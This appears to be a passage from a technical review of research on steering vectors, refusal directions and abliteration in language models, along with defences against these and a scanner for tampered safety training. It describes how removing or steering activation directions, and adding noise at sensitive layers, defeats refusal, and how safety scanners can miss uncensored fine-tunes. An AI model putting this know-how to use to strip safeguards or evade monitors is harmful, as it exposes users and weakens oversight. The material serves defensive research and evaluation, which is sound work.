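*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* looks for a geometric cause of steering's effect on safety. In six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers measured how fast the attack success rate changed as they strengthened vectors for traits such as openness and self-awareness. Without an adversarial prompt, the rate usually moved by less than 15 percentage points, although in one example in Qwen2.5 14B it rose from 4% to 42%. With a simple adversarial template, increases often exceeded 30 points.

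A vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the change in attack success well in five of the six models. Under one template, the correlations were between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors pointing away from refusal raised attack success the most. In Qwen2.5 32B, the fitted line implies that lowering the cosine similarity by 0.1 adds about 19 points of attack success per unit of steering strength. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship. Judging by the p-values, each regression seems to use only about nine vectors, so the exact slopes are uncertain.

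When the researchers subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25%. A vector's overlap with that direction therefore predicts the damage to safety much better than it explains it. Other refusal directions could account for some of the remaining damage, and later layers could rebuild the subtracted component.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn which direction to remove from the steering vector so that the steered model is at least as likely to refuse harmful prompts as the unsteered model. The vector must also keep its intended effect and must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. Whenever the current solution breaks one of these two constraints, the algorithm gives that constraint more weight.

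They tested vectors for three behaviours under seven conditions, which included plain prompts and three attack methods that they had left out of training. These are the average attack success rates in per cent:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
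| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect. At normal strength, refusals of harmless XSTest questions were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can largely be separated from the useful part.

The method may also add some protection of its own, since it lowered attack success below the unsteered level in both Qwen models. Part of this effect may be a push towards refusal. Subtracting a component from a vector is the same as adding a fixed vector in the opposite direction, and the training objective rewards extra refusal. In one test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points. But a simple push can't explain the whole effect, because the corrected vectors also lowered attack success in the Qwen models when the researchers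 reversed the vectors' sign, which would have reversed the push.

Researchers have reported that steering with random vectors can weaken refusal, even though such vectors have almost no component along a refusal direction. One plausible explanation is that a large enough push in any direction moves activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle.

A random vector can do damage without leading from harmful prompts to harmless ones, so a model with no safety direction could still be vulnerable to one. This counts against Teo and colleagues' premise that linear steering needs a direction leading from one group of prompts to the other. The size of the risk presumably depends on the model and the length of the vector, since random directions had little effect in some experiments that used them as controls.

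## Training models to refuse when activations are disturbed

Developers can train a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed. Hiding the refusal direction does not protect a model if other disturbances, such as random vectors, can still stop it from refusing. In principle, this training works however the model represents safety in its activations, and it does not require making harm harder for a monitor to detect.

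Hiding the refusal signal can also bring little benefit. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited models' weights to make it harder to extract. After the extracted direction was removed, the edited Llama 3 8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the unedited model. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points, but its rate of harmful output stayed about the same.

### Random noise at sensitive layers

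Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, first measured how well refusal withstands random noise. They took 100 harmful prompts, added noise to one layer at a time while the model wrote its reply, and had another model judge the reply. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct rarely gave harmful replies without noise, but it gave them on 45% of prompts when noise was added to its most sensitive layer. For 89% of prompts, there was at least one layer where noise led to a harmful reply. They collected 4,862 such failures from eight models into a benchmark, ASABench, which records the layer of each failure.

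They describe these disturbances as small, but the noise is as long as the activation itself. They rescale a random vector δ to match the activation h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. Two vectors with D entries and the same μ and σ have the same length, √(D(μ² + σ²)). If μ is close to zero, δ′ is also nearly perpendicular to h, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. Along any one fixed direction, however, the noise is typically only 1/√D of the activation's length, or 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

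Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) adds this noise during fine-tuning, at the layer that ASABench lists for each prompt. The loss is cross-entropy on the model's original safe reply, so the model learns to give that reply despite the noise. Gu and colleagues trained six models for 20 steps each. They then averaged the trained and original weights, giving the trained weights a share λ of at most 0.5. For each model, they chose the largest λ that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, within 5 points of the original.

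The table shows the share of ASABench test cases in which noise still succeeded, averaged over the most sensitive layer and its neighbours, and the effect on two ability tests. All figures except λ are percentages.

| Model | λ | Noise succeeded | GSM8K correct | CommonsenseQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 0.2 | 32 → 18 | 39 → 34 | 36 → 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.5 | 57 → 22 | 76 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
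| Qwen2.5 7B base | 0.3 | 42 → 23 | 65 → 62 | 78 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 29 → 9 | 91 → 87 | 84 → 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.2 | 40 → 19 | 41 → 50 | 68 → 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.1 | 35 → 28 | 82 → 79 | 78 → 78 |

The two models with λ = 0.5 had the largest relative gains, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept only a tenth of the training and gained little. The researchers chose λ to limit losses on CommonsenseQA, so the small losses there are not independent evidence that LAPT is harmless.

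The gains are less certain than they appear in the table. In a separate check, the judge model's labels matched human labels on only 79% of replies. The comparison also lacks a control model trained on the same safe replies without noise, so ordinary fine-tuning could explain part of the improvement.

Gu and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still refuse when the refusal direction is removed. There is little reason to expect the training to help much, because noise that shifts the activation by 1.6% of its length along each direction rarely gives the model practice at refusing without its main refusal signal.

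### Matching the activations of plain and reworded requests

Adversarial prompts move activations in more systematic ways than random noise does. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) therefore uses pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a reworded version that the original model answered. Training pulls the activations for the reworded version towards those for the plain one:

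loss = Σ ‖h_trained(reworded) − h_original(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens that end both inputs, usually about six formatting tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts paired with themselves, to keep their activations from changing.

Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), the output-level counterpart of ACT, uses the same pairs but trains the model to write the original model's reply to the plain request. For a reasoning model, that reply can include thousands of tokens of reasoning. ACT does not train on the reply, so the compute it needs does not grow with the length of the reasoning.

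*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* compares ACT and BCT on five reasoning models, with about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each model. The static test uses fixed reworded requests that the models had not seen in training. For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, gave it up to 40 attempts per request, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. Each cell gives the percentage for the undefended model, then ACT, then BCT.

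| Model | Static attacks succeeded | Adaptive attacks succeeded | MMLU correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |

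On the static test, ACT did much better than BCT on the two Qwen models, and the differences on the other three were small. Its advantage was clearer on the adaptive test, where it beat BCT on four models and tied on one. ACT also reduced the models' general ability more, lowering MMLU accuracy by 3 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.4 for BCT. The study did not measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

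ACT's advantage may come from preparing the model to refuse before it starts reasoning, whereas BCT seems to make refusal depend on a safe chain of reasoning. The researchers replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured answering. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models followed it and complied. In a variant where Qwen3 8B could continue this reasoning, the ACT version wrote another 342 tokens on average before turning towards refusal, and then refused 95% of the time.

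Even a loss of zero would guarantee only that the reply's first token has the same probabilities as after the plain request. Later tokens can still attend to the rewording, which the loss does not apply to. ACT also copies how the original model handles the plain request, so it cannot help if that model already answers it.

The method gave weaker protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. With 500 training pairs, adaptive attacks still succeeded on 37 to 96% of test cases, depending on the model.

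### Removing the refusal direction during training

Another family of methods trains the model while making the same change to its activations that an attacker with the weights would make. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) introduced ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction at random while the model processes harmful training prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. Fine-tuning can move the direction, so ReFAT recomputes it at regular intervals. DeepRefusal, from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), computes one direction at the start and removes it at random layers and tokens. It also trains the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

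A model trained this way could simply move its refusals to a new direction, which a new search might find. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by making the model learn several independent ways to refuse. Their training has ten rounds. In each one they:

1. search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues
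2. add it to the directions from earlier rounds
3. remove all of these from every layer and token on 5,000 harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse without them

If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions found so far, the removal step is

h → h − QQᵀh

This removes each direction and every combination of them. On 4,700 harmless prompts, nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's token probabilities close to their original values.

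Coalson and Hong also tested earlier defences. For each model, they computed two directions, one by difference-in-means and one by optimisation, and removed each separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after each removal, with difference-in-means first.

| Model | No defence | Recovery examples | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Ten-round training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
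| Llama 2 7B | 66.5 / 63.5 | 1.0 / 6.5 | 7.0 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0 / 93.0 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 17.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 / 93.0 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0 / 44.0 | 42.5 / 22.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 9.0 / 6.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

DeepRefusal helped every model, but a single optimised direction still produced harmful replies to 37.5% of prompts in Llama 3 8B. We would expect this if some of the refusal behaviour had moved. ReFAT is missing from the table because Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce its published results.

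Latent adversarial training searches for changes to activations that cause harmful replies, then trains the model to resist them. Removing a simple difference-in-means direction still defeated it on more than half of the prompts in two models. Such training normally limits the size of each change, so it may never include one as large as full removal of a direction.

The recovery-example method trains only on text, using replies that start harmfully and then recover with a refusal, and never alters an activation. Surprisingly, it gave strong protection against direction removal in three of the four models. Resistance to removal therefore doesn't prove that a method was designed to restructure the activations.

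Ten-round training did best overall, averaging 2.5% harmful replies across the table. The next best method, which is not shown, disturbs only the input embeddings and averaged 5.5%. Six prompt attacks also had their lowest average success rate against ten-round training, at 1.6%, but its lead over latent adversarial training (2.1%) was not statistically significant.

The training increased over-refusal much more in some models than in others. Llama 3 8B answered 92% of 50 harmless XSTest questions after ten-round training, down from 98%. Llama 2 7B fell from 72% to 46%, and Gemma 2 9B from 100% to 76%. Even after training, Llama 3 8B still produced harmful content in at least 83.5% of cases when its reply already began with a few compliant words.

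### Longer and more varied refusals

The success of recovery examples suggests that the wording of refusals affects how easily someone can remove them. Ordinary refusals are short and repetitive. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then explicitly refuses and gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

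They then computed new directions for each model and removed the one that weakened refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. The arrows show the effect of this removal. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | Refusal, original model | Refusal, extended version | MMLU, extended version | Coherent replies, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 100.0 → 89.1 |
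| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 100.0 → 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 100.0 → 96.2 |

These are large effects for a change of training data. Before removal, training on extended refusals lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. But the judge model rated replies only as safe or unsafe, so gibberish could again count as refusal. This may matter most for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled after removal. The researchers didn't test whether the extended versions refuse harmless requests more often.

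Their explanation for the result does not fit all the data. They argued that the extended models keep refusing because removal causes a smaller drop in the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The drop was smaller, but in Llama 2 the original model still had the larger distance after removal (83 against 61), although it refused only 21% of harmful prompts and the extended version refused 93%. A large distance is evidently not enough to cause refusal.

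A simpler explanation is that the refusal signal appears later in the response. An extended refusal opens with a neutral overview, much as an answer might, so the refusal itself can come dozens of tokens later. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed their candidate directions from activations on the prompt, which may contain little about a refusal that is still far off. They did not compute directions at the point where the refusal begins, so their results don't show whether the signal is spread over many directions or only appears later.

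The variety of the openings may matter too. At the last layer, one step of training on a reply that begins with token y pushes the activation roughly along

u_y − Σ π(v) u_v

where u_v is the fixed vector for token v and π(v) its current probability. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful prompt in nearly the same direction. Different first tokens push them in different directions.

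A matrix's stable rank measures this spread. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the pushes are parallel, and 4 if they are equally long and divide evenly among four perpendicular directions.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the activation changes from training on the first token of refusals explained the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B. Repetitive openings were associated with a concentrated direction that was easy to remove. Varying the openings could raise the stable rank and make refusals harder to remove. The evidence comes from one small model and partly from synthetic fine-tuning, but it suggests that developers could add varied refusal openings to other training inexpensively. Extended refusals already have some of this variety, because each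 begins with its own topic.

### Effects on the geometry of refusal

These methods make different assumptions about how a model represents safety. LAPT doesn't need a direction, because it spreads noise over the whole space. ACT assumes only that the original model handles plain harmful requests correctly, and it could copy a curved feature as easily as a linear one. The removal methods assume that refusal has linear directions that a search can find. Extended refusals assume that the wording of a refusal determines how concentrated those directions are.

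After ACT, a single direction still controlled refusal in two of the five models. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* computes this direction as the average difference between the trained and original models' activations on reworded requests. For Qwen3 8B, subtracting it from the trained model at the strongest setting lowered the refusal rate to 1%. Adding it to the original model raised refusal of reworded harmful requests to 100% and of harmless ones to 21%. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 1.7B, though adding the direction made the original model refuse 56% of harmless requests. Results for the other three models were partial. For example, subtracting the direction from the trained Gemma 4 E4B left its refusal rate at 98%.

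This direction probably existed before the training. If ACT succeeds, the trained model's activations on a reworded request are close to the original model's activations on the plain request. The average difference between the two models on reworded requests is then close to the gap between plain and reworded requests in the original model. So ACT appears to move reworded requests into a region that already led to refusal. That should help a linear monitor recognise them, but anyone who can alter the activations may be able to move them back.

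Training on text can also leave the geometry largely unchanged. Recovery examples gave Gemma 2 9B little protection against direction removal. Coalson and Hong examined a prompt attack that still succeeded on 82% of requests to this model and found that it reduced the component along the refusal direction by 96%. Restoring that component cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. A steering defence that protects this direction would therefore still have worked on that model.

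Ten-round training made individual directions redundant. With all ten training directions removed from Llama 3 8B, harmful replies rose only from 0% to 1%. In a variant trained with only the newest direction removed each round, they rose to 97%. But the first model was trained with these same ten directions removed, so the newly computed directions in the earlier table are a harder test, and removing one of those still produced 17% harmful replies.

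The first five directions also remained readable in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. A model can therefore stop depending on any one direction and still keep linear signals that a monitor could use.

Storing several copies of the refusal signal at one layer would not be enough to make refusal non-linear. Suppose harmful prompts produce (4, 4), harmless ones produce (0, 0), and the model refuses if either entry exceeds 2. Removing either entry leaves the other to trigger a refusal, but removing the difference-in-means direction, (4, 4), sets both entries to zero. The same happens with any number of copies.

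Removing the difference in means at one layer and token makes the two averages equal there. By the theorem from *LEACE*, no linear predictor can then do better than a constant guess there. A model that still refuses must either use a non-linear feature there or pick up the distinction at another layer or token, where it may lie along a different direction. Ten-round training kept harmful replies at or below 1.5% after the difference in means was removed, so its models must do at least one of these. Picking up the distinction elsewhere would leave safety linear at every layer.

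Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced non-linear mechanisms, because the last five directions had a cosine similarity of about zero with activations on all prompts. This is weak evidence, since these five may be the best of a poor set of candidates. Comparing linear and non-linear probes at each layer, with all ten directions removed, would test the suggestion more directly.

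## How to test a claim that linear steering no longer works

When a steering attack fails on a retrained model, the training may have removed the weakness or only hidden it from that particular attack. The refusal score looks the same in both cases. Researchers working on image classifiers and on erasing concepts from activations ran into this problem earlier, and their work suggests what a convincing test needs.

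### Image defences that only obstructed the gradient

Changes to an image too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find such changes by following the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel affects the classifier's output. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and got past seven of them.

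They blame a problem they call obfuscated gradients, where the usual gradient-based search fails even though images that fool the classifier still exist. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause this. The defence can include a step that has no usable gradient, add randomness to the network or its input, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

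Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. Raising a pixel from 122 to 123 has no effect because both values round to 120, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But raising it from 124 to 126 changes the rounded value from 120 to 130, and the classifier reacts to that change as it would without the defence. The weakness is still there, but gradient searches can't find it.

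The standard search for a steering vector also depends on the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If fine-tuning brings these averages together, the search fails, but later layers may still respond to a different vector, as they do in the two-dimensional example. A good test therefore needs adaptive evaluation, in which testers choose their methods with full knowledge of how the defence works. JBShield looked secure until researchers tested it this way.

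### Concepts hidden from one class of classifier

Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute, such as a person's gender, from them. Activations have linear guardedness for a concept if no linear classifier can predict the concept from them better than a constant guess. *LEACE* proves that, for convex losses, this holds exactly when the classes have the same average activation. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and classifiers with extra labels got around it in Ravfogel and colleagues' BERT experiment.

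Kernel erasure aims to hide the concept from nonlinear classifiers too. A kernel measures how similar two activations are, and using one is equivalent to giving a linear classifier extra inputs computed from the original ones. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, adds their squares and products. If the two classes have the same average on every original and added input, quadratic classifiers do no better than a constant guess.

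Other curved classifiers may still succeed. Suppose harmless prompts produce an activation x of −1 or 1, each half the time. Harmful prompts produce 0 half the time, and −√2 and √2 a quarter of the time each.

| Average of | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 2 |

A classifier trained on x and x² learns nothing useful from these data. But (x² − 1)² equals 0 for every harmless prompt and 1 for every harmful one, so a classifier of degree four can classify them all correctly. Similar examples exist for polynomials of any degree.

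Information about harm is hidden from every classifier only if harmful and harmless prompts produce the same distribution of activations. A model with that property at every layer and token could not refuse only the harmful prompts, so the test must determine who can still use the information. Teo and colleagues mention linear guardedness in their review of related work as a stricter standard than the failure of a probe, but they did not apply it to their own models.

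### Separation as a sign of safety training

Activation geometry can also serve as evidence that a model is safe. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner for companies that download open weights and want to check for tampering with the safety training. The scanner takes 10 to 40 seconds per model and doesn't use the model's replies.

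It covers three concepts: harmful content, prompt injection and refusal. Each has 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as a question about building an explosive at home and one about building a birdhouse. The scanner takes the activations at the last token, computes a difference-in-means direction, and measures

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average components of the two classes along the direction, and σ is their pooled standard deviation. The scanner tries layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the one with the largest separation. A model passes if its lowest separation on the three concepts is above 3.5. It gets a warning if the lowest is between 2 and 3.5, and the verdict "No safety training detected" if it is below 2. If the components are normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold sorts 96% of prompts correctly at a separation of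 3.5 and 84% at a separation of 2.

Messenger scanned 14 models and gave each one 20 harmful requests. The table shows each model's separation for harmful content and how often it complied.

| Type of model | Number | Separation | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, except Mistral 7B | 6 | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5 to 57 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1 | 1.39 | 95 |
| Base models without instruction tuning | 2 | 0.48 to 0.69 | 75 to 88 |
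| Fine-tuned on data without refusals | 2 | 1.32 to 1.38 | 82 to 95 |
| Edited to disable refusal | 2 | 3.33 to 4.54 | 93 to 100 |
| "Uncensored" fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.45 | 97 |

Lower separation was associated with higher compliance across all 14 models, with a correlation of −0.546. But among the eight models with a separation above 3.5, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about −0.14, so above that level the score is of little use for judging how safe a model is.

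Two of those eight, the uncensored fine-tune and an edited version of Gemma 2 9B, complied with nearly everything. The scanner's optional second check compares a model's direction with one stored from a trusted copy. To pass, a model needs a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation below 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the edited Gemma, but at the layer where the original Gemma's separation was best, the edited model was within both limits, with a similarity of 0.83 and a change in separation of about 15%. It fails only at other layers, where the similarity fell as low as 0.70. Neither check catches the uncensored fine-tune.

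When Messenger recalculated the thresholds with one model left out at a time, the scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Always answering "pass" would have classified seven correctly. In two of the four errors, the category label may be wrong, since Mistral 7B Instruct is labelled safe but complied with 95% of harmful requests.

The scores can also be too high, because the scanner fits the direction and measures the separation on the same 32 prompts. If a model's activations did not differ between the classes and varied equally along 100 directions, the fitted direction would still give a separation of about √(2 × 100/16) ≈ 3.5, just enough to pass. This effect must be much smaller in the two base models, which scored below 0.7, but it could be larger in a new kind of model. Measuring the separation on fresh prompts would avoid this.

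### How a safe model could fail the scan

The model in the two-dimensional example refuses every harmful prompt, yet its activations have the same average on harmful and harmless prompts. The separation between them is zero apart from sampling noise, so the scanner would report that the model has no safety training.

No model in Messenger's set tests this possibility. All five that scored below 2 complied with at least 75% of harmful requests, so the thresholds come only from models in which low separation and unsafe behaviour go together. The closest case to a wrongful failure is the unedited Gemma 2 9B, which complied with 5% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of any model. It would still receive a warning, because Messenger recommends using the lower end of each score's 95% interval instead of the score itself, and Gemma's lower end is 2.91.

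The compressed models might fail as well, though nobody appears to have scanned them. Linear probes for harm were less accurate on them at the last layer, but the scanner reads middle layers. Qwen's FJLT version could pass, because only its last eight layers contain the projection. These models would be more likely to fail the second check, because when the reference is the original refusal direction, any retraining that moves or disperses that direction looks like tampering.

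The recommended procedure could make such a mistake permanent. Messenger warns that the scanner should not be the only safety check and advises behavioural tests for models that pass, but recommends blocking models that fail or escalating them for review. A company that blocks a safe model at this point never runs the behavioural test that would clear it. Testing the models that fail as well would solve this and add little time, since Messenger's 20 requests took only two to three minutes per model.

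In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for researchers to validate internal indicators before treating them as safety metrics. Validating this scanner would require models that refuse reliably but have little linear separation. The compressed models would be good test cases if they turn out to refuse reliably with little linear separation in their middle layers.

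### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also appears to support the idea that safety is non-linear. The researchers looked for a subspace, meaning all combinations of a limited set of directions, that contains safety information and little else. Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the model's weights have such a subspace. They find the main directions of the weight change that alignment produced and use them to limit later changes.

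To compare two sets of weight changes or activations, the researchers find the fewest main directions that account for a chosen share of each set's total squared size. If these directions are the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

MSO stands for Mode Subspace Overlap, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The value is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For subspaces with 200 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space, that is about 0.10, so only higher values indicate shared structure.

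Ponkshe and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on either mathematics problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along the main alignment directions. With a quarter of these directions, Llama 3.2 1B reached 21% accuracy in mathematics and a harmfulness score of 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 17% and 3.05 for the same number of directions from a random matrix. Because the alignment directions strengthened both kinds of learning, the researchers conclude that these directions reflect learning in general. Llama 2 7B fits this conclusion less well, since the alignment directions barely helped mathematics (24% against 23%) but clearly increased harmfulness (2.34 against 1.91).

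In a direct comparison of the weight changes, those from alignment and harmful fine-tuning were never the pair that overlapped most. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the changes from mathematics and harmful fine-tuning.

To compare activations, the researchers used 5,000 prompts from a mathematics dataset and 5,000 from each of two harmful datasets. The activation subspaces for every pair of datasets overlapped more than random subspaces would. But the two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics dataset. The researchers conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs".

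That conclusion doesn't follow from the overlap measure, MSO, which measures whether two groups extend along the same directions but not where along those directions they lie. Suppose harmful prompts produce (5, 1) and (5, −1), and harmless ones produce (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). Both classes have the same main direction, (1, 0), so their overlap is 1, the highest possible value. But a vertical line separates them, and the difference-in-means vector is (10, 0). If we first subtracted each class's average, both would have the main direction (0, 1), and the overlap would again be 1.

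The results from Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with successful steering and with the flat boundaries that Saglam and colleagues found. Ponkshe and colleagues set two conditions for a safety subspace among the weights: changes that affect safety should lie mostly inside it, and unrelated changes should hardly touch it. A steering vector doesn't have to meet either. It only has to change refusal in one model at one layer, even if it also affects other abilities or stops working after the next round of fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that influential directions could still be useful for controlling activations.

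The lack of a stable safety subspace is a reason to recompute directions after every round of training, whether to defend a model or to test it, but it is not evidence that the model resists steering.

### What a defender should measure

The first step is to measure how the model behaves without steering, on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous. Sample size matters because a model with no failures on 100 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

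Every test also needs a control model trained with the same data and settings but without the defence, because fine-tuning alone can raise the refusal rate. Under vector addition, the original Qwen2 0.5B refused 1% of harmful prompts, the bottleneck version 11%, and the plain fine-tuned control 19%, so the bottleneck provided no additional protection. FJLT reached 54%, a real gain over the control, though with a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

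The search for steering vectors should cover all layers and token positions, and it should include vectors optimised for their effect on refusal, as in the work of Wollschläger and colleagues. It should also include tests that remove several directions together. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control but a poor search method. Among 1,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with it.

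Testers should also try each vector at several lengths. If only the longer vectors work on a defended model, the training has probably raised the length needed to steer it without removing the direction. Testers should count only coherent replies, though, because a long enough vector can make any model produce gibberish.

A failed search for a steering vector is convincing only if the same search succeeds where a working vector is known to exist. At the last layer, a long enough vector can always make one first token score higher than another, so a search that can't change the first token there is faulty. Testers should also try the original model's vector on the defended model. If that vector works and the newly computed one does not, the new search has missed a usable direction.

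A test should also check whether the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts really coincide. Even if they do, sampling noise will separate the measured averages by a distance of about √(2T/n), where n is the number of prompts per class and T is the total variance within each class. For T = 4,096 and n = 128, that is 8 units. A measured distance near this value is consistent with no true difference, while a much larger one means the difference in means still contains a signal.

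Testers can train linear and non-linear probes on the same activations at every layer to find out whether the model represents harm non-linearly. Probes show only what can be read from the activations, so testers also need to intervene on them. For a matched pair such as the explosive and birdhouse questions, they can copy the whole last-token activation from the harmless run into the harmful run at one layer. If the model then answers, the information behind its refusal passes through that activation. If copying the activation makes the model answer but changing it along a few fixed directions does not, the representation there is probably non-linear. If copying the activation changes nothing, the refusal depends on other tokens or layers, and failed steering at that point is weak evidence about linearity.

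The test should include prompt-based attacks, because a change that blocks steering may leave the model just as vulnerable to them, or more vulnerable. A study would need about 320 prompts per model version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the original Llama 2 and its FJLT version under the GCG attack.

Tests of usefulness should include tasks unlike the training data. The FJLT version of Llama 2 had slightly better perplexity on general instructions than the bottleneck version (10.6 against 11.4, where lower is better). But on writing database queries, its score for word overlap with the correct answers was less than half as high (6.9 against 14.3). Tests should also cover unrelated concepts. In plots of Llama 2's activations, the classes for truthfulness, emotion and safety were all mixed together under FJLT, while only the safety classes were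 mixed together under the bottleneck. The FJLT result therefore looks more like general damage to the model than a new way of representing harm.

The last measurement is the effect on monitors. Testers should train a new monitor on each version of the model and compare how many harmful prompts the monitors catch at the same false-alarm rate.

How researchers report these tests also matters. In their review, Ulurmak and Kurban record each attack result with its target model, judge, access assumptions and number of attempts, and each defence result with how much the defence reduced the model's usefulness. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

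### The checklist applied to the compressed models

Teo and colleagues did more than many evaluations of this kind, but their tests leave the central claim open.

| What to measure | What the tests included | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful prompts without steering | 100 prompts for each model | Done |
| Over-refusal without steering | 100 ordinary prompts, none chosen to sound dangerous | Partly done |
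| Plain fine-tuning as a control | Both training settings in the main steering test, only the FJLT settings in most others, none for GCG or the probes | Partly done |
| All layers and token positions | A difference-in-means search over all of them | Done |
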